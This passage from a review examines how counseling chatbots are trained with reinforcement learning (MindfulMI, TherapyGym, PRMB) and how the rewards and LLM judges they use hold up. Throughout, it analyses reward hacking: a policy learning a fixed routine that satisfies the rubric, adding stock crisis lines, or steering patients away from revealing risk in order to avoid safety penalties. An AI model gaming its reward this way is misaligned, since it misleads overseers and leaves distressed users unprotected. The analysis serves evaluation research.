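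The table shows the results with GPT-4o writing the replies. A classifier with an accuracy of just over 70% labeled the techniques. Success means the client ended the session motivated to change. The last column comes from a separate test on real AnnoMI conversations and shows how often the agent's next reply used the same technique as the human counselor's.

| Agent | Reflections per question | Complex reflections | MI-consistent replies | Success | Same technique as human |
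|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI prompt only | 0.28 | 18.9% | 84.3% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| Chain-of-Strategy | 0.32 | 75.2% | 92.4% | 37.9% | 29.7% |
| CAMI | 0.76 | 78.9% | 95.7% | 53.1% | 30.9% |
| MindfulMI, supervised training only | 1.11 | 74.1% | 93.1% | not reported | 39.6% |
| MindfulMI, with GRPO | 1.17 | 63.1% | 94.7% | 46.8% | 44.0% |
| Human counselors, good sessions | 1.28 | 51.4% | 82.4% | – | – |

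Most of the improvement came from supervised training, before GRPO introduced rewards. It raised the ratio of reflections to questions from 0.32 with Chain-of-Strategy to 1.11, and GRPO added 0.06. GRPO directly rewarded technique matching and improved it by 4.4 points, which is about one standard error on the held-out set of 258 turns.

GRPO lowered the share of complex reflections toward the human level, as a matching reward should. This is some evidence that such a reward avoids the overuse of reflections that a reward for reflections encourages. The match with human technique was still only 44%. The study doesn't report how often two good counselors would choose the same technique at the same turn, so 44% could be close to the best achievable match or far below it.

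GPT-4o also gave each session the four MITI global scores. MindfulMI averaged 3.07 to 3.17 out of 5, about level with CAMI. Human counselors in good sessions averaged 3.88 to 4.19, although Yang and colleagues call MindfulMI's scores comparable to theirs. In the CAMI paper, GPT-4o rated the same human sessions at only 2.85 to 3.49. Because the ratings shifted this much between two papers from one team, they can be used to rank agents within a paper but not to show that any agent has reached a human standard.

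The simulated clients may also give MindfulMI an advantage. The number of sessions on each topic is identical in the two papers, so the clients are probably the same 38 profiles, each used five times. Those profiles came from good AnnoMI sessions, and MIThinker trained on 90 of the 110 good sessions. If each profile comes from a different session, at least 18 of the 38 are based on sessions in the training data.

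### What the experts rated, and the missing ablation

Ten experts, most with master's degrees in counseling or psychology, rated MindfulMI's thoughts and sessions. They found MIThinker's readings of the client about as accurate as the oracle thoughts across 60 turns. They rated its readings of belief accurate 80% of the time, against 71% for the oracle, but no difference was statistically significant. In direct comparisons over 40 turns, they preferred MIThinker's thought to the oracle's 32% of the time. They rated MindfulMI's full sessions about the same as CAMI's and well above Chain-of-Strategy's.

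The experts' reasons often had little to do with the choice of technique. For a client who was taking oxycodone while grieving for a grandmother, they preferred MIThinker's thought because it focused on the grief, while step-by-step prompting produced a plan to weigh the pros and cons of the drug. For a student who smoked marijuana, they preferred a general model's reasoning because MIThinker seemed to push her too quickly toward the next stage of change.

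As with DynaOpt, the experts did not rate the version with only supervised training, so their ratings can't show whether GRPO improved the counseling or only the score.

The paper also reports no runs that leave out one of the three rewards. It only compares training with and without GRPO, so the technique reward could account for all of the small gain or none of it. Training with fewer of the rewards can expose gaming that a combined score hides. *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026) describes a model that plays patients with substance-use disorders, also trained by GRPO on three rewards. Two of the rewards encouraged the model to use particular parts of its prompt. When trained on only one of these two, the model copied the prompt text word for word. The weighted combination reduced the copying.

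### How far prompting gets

Prompting can produce some of this behavior without a reward. Sun and colleagues had six MI experts judge replies to 100 conversation excerpts. The experts rated replies as closer to MI principles and a better fit with the conversation when the model was told to choose a technique before replying. Chain-of-Strategy, which uses this approach, raised success with simulated clients from 31.5% to 37.9%.

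In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) compared prompting and training more directly, using turns in which the client argues against change. They tested three versions of Qwen3-8B. The first only received an added instruction to accept the client's resistance without dropping the goal. The second learned to imitate good replies through supervised training. The third learned through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. The rejected replies were confrontational. An LLM judge compared each version with the original model on 142 new turns, with a score of 0.50 meaning no change.

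| Version | Keeps the change goal alive | Respects the client's view and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Supervised training | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| DPO against confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The instruction did better than either kind of training on both measures, and its small loss on the change goal was within the margin of error. DPO also made the model concede too much. When a client said he drank five or six beers over a whole evening, never many in a row, the original model pointed out that this could still be binge drinking. The DPO-trained model called it a good point and dropped the concern.

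This result does not apply directly to MIThinker, which used a different method and trained on thoughts. The instruction also asked for much the same behavior that the judge was scoring. The judge's scores are open to question too, because three trained coders agreed poorly when rating the same kind of single reply, especially on whether it kept the focus on the goal (a weighted kappa of 0.13).

CAMI is the strongest case for prompting. At each turn, it infers the client's stage of change, moves through a tree of 59 specific topics, chooses up to two techniques, writes candidate replies and picks the most coherent. Yang and colleagues found that removing the topic search lowered success with GPT-4o from 53.1% to 38.4%, barely above Chain-of-Strategy. Finding the topic that mattered to the client therefore contributed far more than choosing the technique. The simulator probably exaggerates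 this difference, because each client has a preset motivating topic and the tree began with topics from the same transcripts. The experts who rated CAMI found that it still asked too many questions and kept reflecting on the positive side of the client's problem behavior.

The best-supported benefit of training MIThinker is speed. MindfulMI took 4.8 seconds per reply with GPT-4o, while CAMI took 32.8, or about 20 if its steps run in parallel. A user in distress would notice that difference, but most of it comes from replacing CAMI's chain of prompts with one small model, which supervised training alone might have made possible.

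## TherapyGym: rewarding a whole session for cognitive-therapy skill

MIThinker receives a reward for each turn, but the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) is meant for whole sessions, so using it as a reward means scoring complete conversations. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small language model. The team, based mainly at Stanford University, also checked for reward hacking more thoroughly than the DynaOpt and MIThinker teams did. No real patients took part at any stage.

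### The training loop

Every conversation in TherapyGym has ten turns, five from each side, which Huang and colleagues compare to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. A language model plays the patient from a profile written in CBT terms. The profile covers the patient's history, core beliefs such as being unlovable, automatic thoughts in a particular situation, and coping habits. The researchers instruct the model to hesitate, reveal deeper concerns gradually, and write no more than three sentences at a time. They expanded 106 profiles from an earlier simulator, Patient-ψ, to 13,093 by generating variations.

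1. The policy, Qwen3-4B, plays the therapist in four separate conversations with the same patient profile. Another small model, Gemma3-4B, plays the patient.
2. An LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reads each finished conversation. It rates all eleven CTRS skills from 0 to 6 and answers yes or no to four safety failures: giving medical advice, failing to address a crisis, failing to address abuse, and failing to address functional impairment, meaning serious trouble with work or daily life.
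3. A formula turns nine of the skill ratings and the four safety flags into one reward.
4. GRPO compares the four rewards and makes the better conversations more likely.

The main run repeated this for 280 updates with 16 patients each, for a total of 17,920 conversations. It took less than four and a half hours and cost about $700, roughly four-fifths of which went to the judge.

In step 4, every word the policy wrote in a conversation gets the same push, so a careless third reply in the best of four conversations becomes more likely along with the good replies around it. The current version of the paper prints GRPO's formula with the group's highest reward in place of the mean, which would give the best conversation no push. Huang and colleagues used the mean in their February 2026 version, so the change is presumably a misprint.

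### How far clinicians and the judge agree

To test whether the judge's ratings are valid, the team built a set of 116 conversations in which seven different language models played the therapist. Two licensed CBT practitioners both rated 23 of the conversations, and each of the other 93 was rated by only one of them.

The table shows the two practitioners' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The last column shows the Spearman correlation between the judge's and the practitioners' rankings of the conversations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

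| Skill | Agreement between clinicians (α) | Judge against clinicians (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Homework | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Feedback | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Collaboration | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Strategy for change | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Agenda | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Understanding | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Focusing on key thoughts | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Applying CBT techniques | 0.35 | dropped |
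| Guided discovery | 0.23 | dropped |

Huang and colleagues removed the last two skills from the reward because the practitioners agreed too little on them. This is sensible, since a policy can't learn reliably from scores that experts disagree on. But both are CBT-specific skills on the CTRS. Guided discovery, in which the therapist helps patients reach their own conclusions, is a large part of what distinguishes CBT from giving good advice.

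The cutoff looks somewhat arbitrary. In the February version, Huang and colleagues dropped skills with an α below 0.4 and reported an α of 0.51 for interpersonal effectiveness. The current version reports 0.37 for that skill and lowers the cutoff to 0.35, which keeps a skill the old cutoff would have excluded. The estimates are also very uncertain because they come from only 23 conversations. The 95% interval for guided discovery runs from about −0.2 to 0.7.

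The judge's average correlation with the practitioners is 0.56, close to the practitioners' average correlation with each other, 0.58. Huang and colleagues also note that human raters of human CBT sessions reached a reliability of 0.59 in the scale's original 1986 study.

A correlation of 0.56 may still overstate how well the judge guides training. The seven therapists in the benchmark ranged from Phi 3.5, a small model, to DeepSeek R1, and in a separate test the judge gave these two average scores of 0.45 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Therapists this different are fairly easy to tell apart. In GRPO, the judge has to rank four conversations between one policy and one patient, where the differences are smaller and its agreement with clinicians is probably lower.

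Huang and colleagues also ran the judge on AnnoMI, the collection of MI transcripts that supplied MIThinker's training data. The judge gave the 110 good sessions an average score of 0.41 and the 23 poor ones an average of 0.13. When a good session and a poor one are picked at random, it scores the good one higher 93% of the time. It also flagged medical advice in 48% of the poor sessions and 7% of the good ones.

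They describe these as real, clinician-led sessions, but *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) identifies them as YouTube videos of actors and says their quality labels come from the videos' titles and descriptions. A video made to demonstrate bad counseling probably makes the faults obvious. The result shows that the judge can recognize deliberately poor practice in human speech, which is much easier than ranking four similar conversations.

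The judge is weaker on safety. Clinicians agreed with 61 (47%) of the 129 flags it raised on the benchmark, and it missed only 10 of the failures they had marked. Of its 52 flags for failing to address a crisis, 21 were right. No therapist in the benchmark gave medical advice, so Huang and colleagues inserted it into 30 conversations, and the judge caught all 30. They consider over-flagging the right bias for a screening tool, because missing a crisis is worse than raising a false alarm. But when the flags are used as a training signal, the policy loses reward for conversations that a clinician would find acceptable, and it could learn to avoid the penalty by adding a routine line about crisis support whenever a patient sounds low.

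### What one safety flag costs

The reward for a conversation is:

R = Σ (ratingᵢ / 6) − 0.1 × (number of safety flags)

The sum covers the nine retained skills, each with a weight of 1. If a therapist scores 3 out of 6 on every skill and gets one safety flag, the skill part is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 and the reward is 4.4.

In a figure caption, however, Huang and colleagues describe the reward as a weighted average. If the nine skills are averaged, the same conversation gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Averaging divides the skill part by nine but leaves the penalty at 0.1, which makes the penalty nine times larger relative to the skill part. The table shows the reward under both readings. Its last three rows use the judge's figures for the untrained model, which had a summed skill score of 1.42 and 1.5 flags per conversation.

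| | Skills summed | Skills averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible skill part | 9 | 1 |
| Cost of one flag, in CTRS rating points | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Cost of all four flags, as a share of the highest skill part | 4% | 40% |
| Untrained model's reward, penalty 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.01 |
| Untrained model's reward, penalty 0.2 | 1.12 | −0.14 |
| Untrained model's reward, penalty 1.0 | −0.08 | −1.34 |

Suppose a patient mentions having saved up pills. In conversation A, the therapist asks about the pills and earns 27 rating points over the nine skills, with no flag. In conversation B, the therapist ignores the remark, sets a neater homework task and earns 30 points with one flag. Summing the skills gives A 4.5 and B 4.9, so training pushes the policy toward ignoring the pills. Averaging them gives A 0.50 and B 0.46, so training pushes the policy toward asking about the pills. But if B earned 33 points,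 it would outscore A even with averaging.

Averaging the skill scores fits the rest of the paper better than summing them. Huang and colleagues tried penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 and found that these often made the reward negative early in training. With a penalty of 0.2, the reward for an average untrained conversation falls below zero if the scores are averaged but stays well above zero if they are summed. The February version plots the reward on an axis from 0 to 0.7, which fits the trained model's reward if averaged (about 0.54) but not if summed (5.3). The penalty also had a large effect on behavior, which is hard to explain if each flag lowered the reward by the equivalent of only 0.6 of a rating point, as it would with summing. Anyone who reproduces the method from the printed formula would probably use a penalty nine times too weak.

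Huang and colleagues attribute the unstable training at larger penalties to negative rewards. That can't be the whole explanation, because lowering every reward in a GRPO group by the same amount doesn't affect training. A more likely cause is that a larger penalty makes the safety flags determine which conversation gets the highest reward, and about half of those flags were wrong on the benchmark.

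The four failures also carry the same penalty, so ignoring a suicidal patient lowers the reward as much as failing to address trouble at work. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains a medical model in simulated clinical encounters, allows much larger penalties. Its skill score ranges from 0 to 3 and its total reward from −3 to 3, so penalties can more than cancel the skill score.

### What changed after training

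The two practitioners rated 20 conversations from the untrained model and 20 from the trained one, without knowing which model produced each. The patients' profiles were new to the policy. Skill scores run from 0 to 1, and safety figures are the share of conversations with each type of failure.

| | Clinicians, before | Clinicians, after | Judge, before | Judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
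| Feedback | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Collaboration | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Pacing | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Focusing | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Strategy for change | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Homework | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| **Average skill** | **0.15** | **0.57** | **0.16** | **0.59** |
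| Crisis not addressed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Functional impairment not addressed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Abuse not addressed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Medical advice given | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Average safety failure** | **0.38** | **0.20** | **0.38** | **0.13** |

On the original scale, the clinicians' average rating rose from 0.9 to 3.4 out of 6, a little above the level labeled satisfactory. The same training raised the judge's rating of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.09 to 0.29.

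This is the best evidence so far against gaming, because human raters scored the policy both before and after reinforcement learning, which did not happen for DynaOpt or MIThinker. The judge's average rose by 0.43 and the clinicians' by 0.42. The gains on individual skills also match fairly well. The judge's scores rose more than the clinicians' for feedback (0.62 against 0.44) and less for homework (0.17 against 0.35), but no skill improved only in the judge's scores.

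However, the two clinicians are coauthors of the paper, so they do not meet the condition that the raters had no part in building the reward. Blinding only partly helps, because raters can easily guess that a conversation ending with a behavioral experiment came from the trained model. The clinicians also used the same scale as the judge, so they could credit the same outward signs of skill.

The paper's annotated examples suggest that this can happen. In one, the trained model opens with "Let me try to break this down and offer some perspective and support." Huang and colleagues count this as setting an agenda and as checking what the patient wants from the session, although the sentence names no topic and contains no question. They also count "Let's explore this together" as recognizing the patient's autonomy.

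Another example, on the project's website, shows both an improvement and a gap. A patient says that talking about certain fears makes body and mind recoil "like I'm about to get hurt again", that journaling brings the fear back, and that keeping everything at a distance is lonely. The untrained model answers each message with reassurance. The trained model asks what thought comes up when the patient recoils, slows down to ask where in the body the patient feels the fear, and then suggests a small experiment, sitting with someone called Ivan for five minutes without talking. These are recognizable CBT techniques. But in the three exchanges shown, the model never asks who hurt the patient or whether Ivan is safe to be near. The patient's messages are the same in both versions although the therapist's replies differ, so the excerpt was presumably arranged for comparison and may omit something.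 Still, the clinicians found that the trained model failed to address abuse just as often as the untrained one.

### Prompting and other kinds of training

The untrained model scored very low, partly because of its instructions. The whole therapist prompt is "You are a professional CBT therapist providing help online. Be colloquial and concise." It doesn't mention an agenda or homework, and the model scored almost zero on both.

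Huang and colleagues compared GRPO with three other ways of adapting the same model, using the same judge:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate human CBT therapists' replies from a published collection of transcripts.
- DPO uses the same reward as GRPO but from a fixed set of conversations. For each of about 4,500 patients, the judge scores four conversations, and training favors the best over the worst.
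- GEPA leaves the model as it is and searches for a better prompt with the help of the judge's skill ratings.

| Method | Nine rewarded skills | All eleven skills |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, brief prompt | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| SFT | 0.147 | 0.140 |
| DPO | 0.342 | 0.308 |
| GEPA | 0.493 | 0.470 |
| GRPO | 0.593 | 0.611 |

GRPO scored highest on both averages, and DPO is the fairest comparison because it used the same reward and nearly the same number of judged conversations. But a better prompt alone produced almost three-quarters of GRPO's gain on the rewarded skills. The prompt also scored higher than GRPO on homework (0.34 against 0.17) and slightly higher on interpersonal effectiveness. Much of what GRPO taught the model was probably the rating scale's criteria, which a developer can also write into a prompt. The comparison includes no safety figures, so it can't show whether the better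 prompt made the model safer.

Large models reach similar or higher scores without TherapyGym training. When o3-mini played the patient, the judge gave DeepSeek R1 an average of 0.83, GPT-5 0.76 and o3-mini 0.65. The untrained Qwen3-4B got 0.29 in that test.

Oddly, SFT on real CBT therapists' replies lowered the judge's CBT scores for the model. Real therapists spread their technique over a long session, so a model that copies single replies may show little of it in five replies. The judge may also prefer the way chatbots write. It gave the trained model 0.77 for understanding and 0.78 for interpersonal effectiveness, against 0.62 and 0.69 for the good human sessions in AnnoMI, although both skills matter as much in MI as in CBT. A model this small is unlikely to understand people better than expert demonstrators do. As *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) notes, the AnnoMI transcripts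 keep the hesitations of speech and short responses such as "Right" and "Okay", which look poor on the page. The judge's scores can be used to rank chatbots, but they shouldn't be used to compare chatbots with human therapists.

### Trying to raise the score with words alone

The simplest way to game a CTRS judge would be to sound like a CBT therapist. To test whether this works, Huang and colleagues made two altered copies of each of 320 conversations. In one, they added CBT vocabulary to two or three therapist turns without improving the content. In the other, they made the same turns longer and smoother.

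| Version | CBT terms per conversation | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.87 | 0.232 |
| CBT vocabulary added | 6.38 | 0.228 |
| Longer replies | not reported | 0.227 |

Neither change helped, so vocabulary and length by themselves don't explain a rise from 0.16 to 0.59. RLVER's developers had checked only for length.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that subtler forms of gaming remain possible. The most plausible one involves the chatbot's moves rather than its words. With five replies in which to show nine skills, a policy could learn to name a topic in the first reply, ask whether that makes sense in the second, label a distorted thought in the third, and assign a task in the last. This fixed routine would satisfy much of the rubric for any patient. The judge also reads only the transcript, whereas the judge in ResidencyRL gets the true details of the case. If the chatbot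 misreads a patient and the patient goes along with it, the judge has little evidence of the mistake.

One could test for such a routine by moving the therapist's replies into a conversation with a different patient, much as PAIR matches reflections with the wrong client statements. A judge that responds to the patient's needs should then give a much lower score. The other sign of gaming would be that the trained model's conversations have become more alike, but Huang and colleagues report no measure of this.

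### Other judges, an outside clinician and other patients

The next tests measure whether the gain remains when someone else rates the sessions or plays the patient. The first four rows of the table use the nine rewarded skills, and the last two use all eleven.

| Who rates or plays the patient | Conversations per model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the training judge | 30 | 0.190 | 0.591 |
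| o3-mini as judge | 30 | 0.436 | 0.763 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 30 | 0.311 | 0.790 |
| A clinician outside the project | 10 | 0.189 | 0.689 |
| Consistent MI as patient | 20 | 0.193 | 0.585 |
| SimPatient as patient | 20 | 0.161 | 0.620 |

The trained model wins in every row. Its gain was slightly smaller with o3-mini as the judge than with Claude, and larger with DeepSeek-R1. If the policy had learned a quirk of Claude's, such as a phrase that only Claude overrates, the gain should have shrunk with both of the other judges. However, all three judges used the same rubric, and language models may all score structured, explicit prose higher. The o3-mini judge also agreed less well with clinicians (0.44), so its result is weaker evidence.

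The outside clinician's ratings matter more, because the clinician had no part in building TherapyGym and did not know which model had written which conversation. The reported ratings are surprisingly uniform. Their standard deviation across the ten conversations from the untrained model is 0.012, while raising a single skill by one point changes a conversation's average by 0.019, so the ten totals must have been almost identical. The clinician may have rated by overall impression, or the figures may be mislabeled standard errors. Either way, a gap of 0.5 is too large to be chance variation among ten conversations, but one clinician's ratings can't show how much another would agree.

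The policy's gains were about as large with the two other simulators, which it had never encountered, so it had not just learned how to handle Gemma3-4B. However, simulated patients may all be too forthcoming. To check realism, the team asked a human annotator to match 40 simulated conversations to ten patient profiles, and the annotator got all 40 right. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulator represents the profiles faithfully. It could also mean that the patients give away their core beliefs within five short messages, which would make eliciting them easy. In one conversation with the trained policy, a patient says in the fourth message that the need for control is a defense.

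With the new simulators, the judge also rated the two skills left out of the reward. Guided discovery rose from 0.09 to 0.71 with one simulator and from 0.04 to 0.73 with the other, and the application of CBT techniques rose almost as much. Huang and colleagues see this as evidence that the gains extend beyond the rewarded skills, and it may be. But both skills rose more than the average of the nine that training targeted, which suggests another explanation. The judge gives all eleven ratings in a single answer, so a good overall impression may raise all of them. Human raters often show the same bias, known as the halo effect. ResidencyRL reduces this risk by scoring its rubric in eight groups, each with a separate judge call. TherapyGym's human ratings can't show which explanation is right, because the clinicians agreed least on these two skills.

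### Training without the safety penalty

The most informative test removes the penalty, so the policy earns reward only for CBT skill. Huang and colleagues report all of the judge's scores.

| | Untrained | Trained with penalty | Trained without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Understanding | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Crisis not addressed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Functional impairment not addressed | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
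| Abuse not addressed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average safety failure | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

Without the penalty, skill more than tripled and safety did not improve. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy gamed the skill reward at the expense of safety, but the evidence that safety got worse is weak. An average of 0.43 means about 1.7 failures per conversation, against 1.5 for the untrained model, and with a small number of conversations from a single training run, that difference could be chance. The more certain finding is that the model was about as unsafe after training for CBT skill as before. The CTRS has no item for handling a crisis, and the human therapists whom supervisors rate with it are expected to know what to do when a patient talks about suicide. A policy that starts without that competence gets no reward for learning it.

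The judge rated the model trained without a penalty at 0.87 for understanding, higher than the model trained with one. In the same ratings, the judge found that the model trained without a penalty failed to address a crisis in 70% of conversations.

Adding the penalty reduced failures to 0.13 by the judge's count, while the clinicians put the same model at 0.20. There is a small sign of gaming in how the judge's flags compare with the clinicians'. The judge raised nearly twice as many flags as the clinicians on the benchmark and the same number on the untrained model's conversations, but fewer on the trained model's, about 0.5 per conversation against 0.8. This would be expected if the policy had learned to satisfy the judge in some cases where clinicians still saw a failure. Twenty conversations are too few to be sure, and even by the clinicians' count, failures fell by about half from before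 training.

A model could also reduce the penalty by steering patients away from disclosing a risk, and neither count would catch this. A therapist can fail to address a crisis only if the patient reveals one, so a policy that keeps the conversation on work will elicit fewer mentions of suicide and collect fewer flags. Huang and colleagues don't report how often patients disclosed a risk before and after training. The untrained model's failure rate did depend heavily on who played the patient, at 0.38 with the training setup but 0.09 and 0.16 with the other two simulators. A fairer test would have the patient disclose the same risk at the same point to the untrained and trained models, then compare their responses.

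## Dynalize and PRMB: reward models built on clinicians' judgments

A written scale can reward only what it describes, and TherapyGym's policy learned little about crises from a scale with no item for them. Some developers instead ask clinicians to choose between replies and train a reward model to predict their choices. Clinicians don't have to give reasons, so the model can pick up qualities that are hard to describe in a manual, such as tact or timing. This is still a process reward, because the clinicians judge only the counselor's reply.

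### From choices to a score

Most of these reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The reward model gives each reply a score, and the gap between two scores sets the probability that a clinician will prefer one reply to the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

r_A and r_B are the scores of two replies to the same message. Training adjusts the scores to make the clinicians' choices as probable as possible.

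Suppose the man who drank a bottle of wine gets two replies. Reply A acknowledges how much the broken promise hurts and asks about the hour before the first glass. Reply B assures him that everybody slips. If the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a clinician picks A is 69%. If the clinician picks A, training widens the gap slightly. If the clinician picks B, training narrows it more than twice as strongly, because the prediction was further off. If seven clinicians in ten pick A, the gap settles near 0.85, where the predicted chance is 70%.

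Only the difference between two Bradley-Terry scores has meaning. Adding 5 points to both changes nothing, and two bad replies can be as far apart as two good ones. Unlike MITI scores, Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed levels for "fair" and "good".

Fidelity codes also come with reasons, because the coding manual defines what counts as, for example, a complex reflection. A clinician's choice comes without an explanation, so the reward model has to infer one from the differences between the chosen and rejected replies, some of which will be incidental. If the replies that psychologists chose happened to open with "Okay" slightly more often, the model may learn to reward the word.

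### How far clinicians agree

A preference model also depends on clinicians making similar choices. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about ADHD. On one factor they agreed less often than expected by chance.

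Interviews showed that each psychiatrist applied a coherent philosophy. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to the person's culture. Their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

Some of this disagreement disappears when clinicians choose between replies instead of rating them, because a strict psychiatrist who marks everything a point lower still prefers the same reply. Differences in philosophy remain. Suppose a user mentions having saved up pills, and half the clinicians prefer the reply that asks about the pills directly while the other half prefer the one that keeps the person talking. The reward model will score the two replies about equally, so training gives the policy no guidance on this decision, and incidental features of the wording will determine which reply scores higher.

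### PRMB: can reward models recognize good counseling?

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) provides a test that developers can run on a reward model before training with it. It uses 118 CBT cases of six sessions each. The cases come from the American Psychological Association's website, CBT textbooks and a synthetic collection called DiaCBT, so language models presumably wrote some of the counselors' lines.

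Each of the 13,893 test items stops at one point in a case. The reward model receives summaries of the earlier sessions and the current one, the latest turns, and the candidate replies. The right answer is always the counselor's original reply. In 6,948 items, this reply is paired with one faulty one. The other 6,945 are best-of-four sets, in which the reward model must score the original reply above four faulty ones.

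Ten language models wrote the faulty replies. Zhou and colleagues took the faults from a review that lists 21 kinds of bad experience clients report in therapy, such as a therapist who doesn't listen, one who devalues the client, or a method that doesn't suit the problem. The language models started from a normal counselor's prompt and added a slight deviation that only an expert should notice. Zhou and colleagues then removed replies whose length was far from the original's, so that length alone would not reveal which reply was faulty.

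Some of the 21 categories fit single replies poorly. "Increased problems after therapy" describes how a client fares over months, and it's unclear how one sentence from a counselor could show it. It was also among the hardest categories for the reward models, which may be due more to this poor fit than to weaknesses in the models.

Three licensed CBT practitioners checked 200 of the pairs and picked the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. All three agreed on 84% of the pairs. They agreed far more than the psychiatrists did, but one reply in each pair had been deliberately made worse using a language model. As with TherapyGym's benchmark, agreement would probably be lower on the closer comparisons that come up in training.

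Zhou and colleagues tested 16 reward models and LLM judges. The table shows how often a selection of them gave the right answer.

| Model | Type | Pairs | Best-of-four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | LLM judge | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | LLM judge | 83.7% | 62.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 83.7% | 60.9% |
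| gpt-oss-20b | LLM judge | 75.0% | 48.6% |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | Reward model | 70.5% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | LLM judge | 65.1% | 40.0% |
| Random guess | – | 50% | 20% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the drop between the last two columns that tests on pairs overestimate how well reward models would work in practice. Some drop is inevitable, because a model has four chances to make a mistake in each set. If the top model's errors were independent, it would get 0.865⁴, or 56%, of the sets right, but it got 67%. All 16 models did better than this calculation predicts, so their errors must cluster on particular items. In some of these, the original reply may be weak.

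Asking an LLM judge to reason step by step didn't help much. It lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the sets from 62.7% to 57.8% and Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the pairs to 50%, which is chance. Giving the judges relevant CBT material was the only technique that improved all three judges tested. It raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the sets by about three points.

PRMB is useful to developers only if a high score on it predicts better chatbots. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had four small language models write 16 replies to each prompt, and each reward model picked the reply it scored highest. They then compared the picks with the real counselor's reply using BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. Reward models that ranked higher on PRMB tended to pick replies closer to the counselor's, with a rank correlation of 0.70. For RewardBench2, a general-purpose test, the correlation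 was 0.63. Judging from the reported significance levels, only nine reward models took part, so the difference between the two correlations means little.

The measure of quality is also close to circular, because PRMB rewards preferring the counselor's own reply and BERTScore rewards choosing something like it. MIThinker's reward has the same weakness, since a different but equally good reply scores lower. Picking one reply out of 16 also optimizes the score less strongly than training a policy on it for thousands of replies.

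### When the reward model has learned a judge's taste

Reward models trained specifically on counseling can predict ratings of counseling replies more accurately than general-purpose ones. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o rate replies to real and synthetic client messages on seven principles, including empathy, clarity and support for self-exploration. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on 34,329 pairs of replies whose ratings differed by at least one point out of five. On new pairs, their models predicted the higher-rated reply about 98% of the time, compared with 58%, 69% and 87% for three general-purpose reward models.

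Two therapists who checked 200 pairs agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 92% and 85% of them, and with each other in 87%. The reward models therefore seem to predict GPT-4o's choices better than the therapists do. They must have learned GPT-4o's preferences, including where these differ from the therapists'.

Zhang and colleagues then trained small Llama models with this signal and had GPT-4o compare their replies with its own. The best version won 87% of the comparisons, but it also wrote longer replies. When they asked both models for replies of similar length, its win rate fell to 77%. The same model trained only on the original pairs fell from 73% to 49%, and a smaller one from 69% to 46%, so both lost their lead over GPT-4o. The hired therapists found the best version less clear than GPT-4o when its length wasn't limited.

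In the runs that used the original pairs, the share of wins rose and then fell during training. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of reward hacking. A larger study has since followed the same curve with a reward model built on psychologists' choices.

### MindEval, the outside measure

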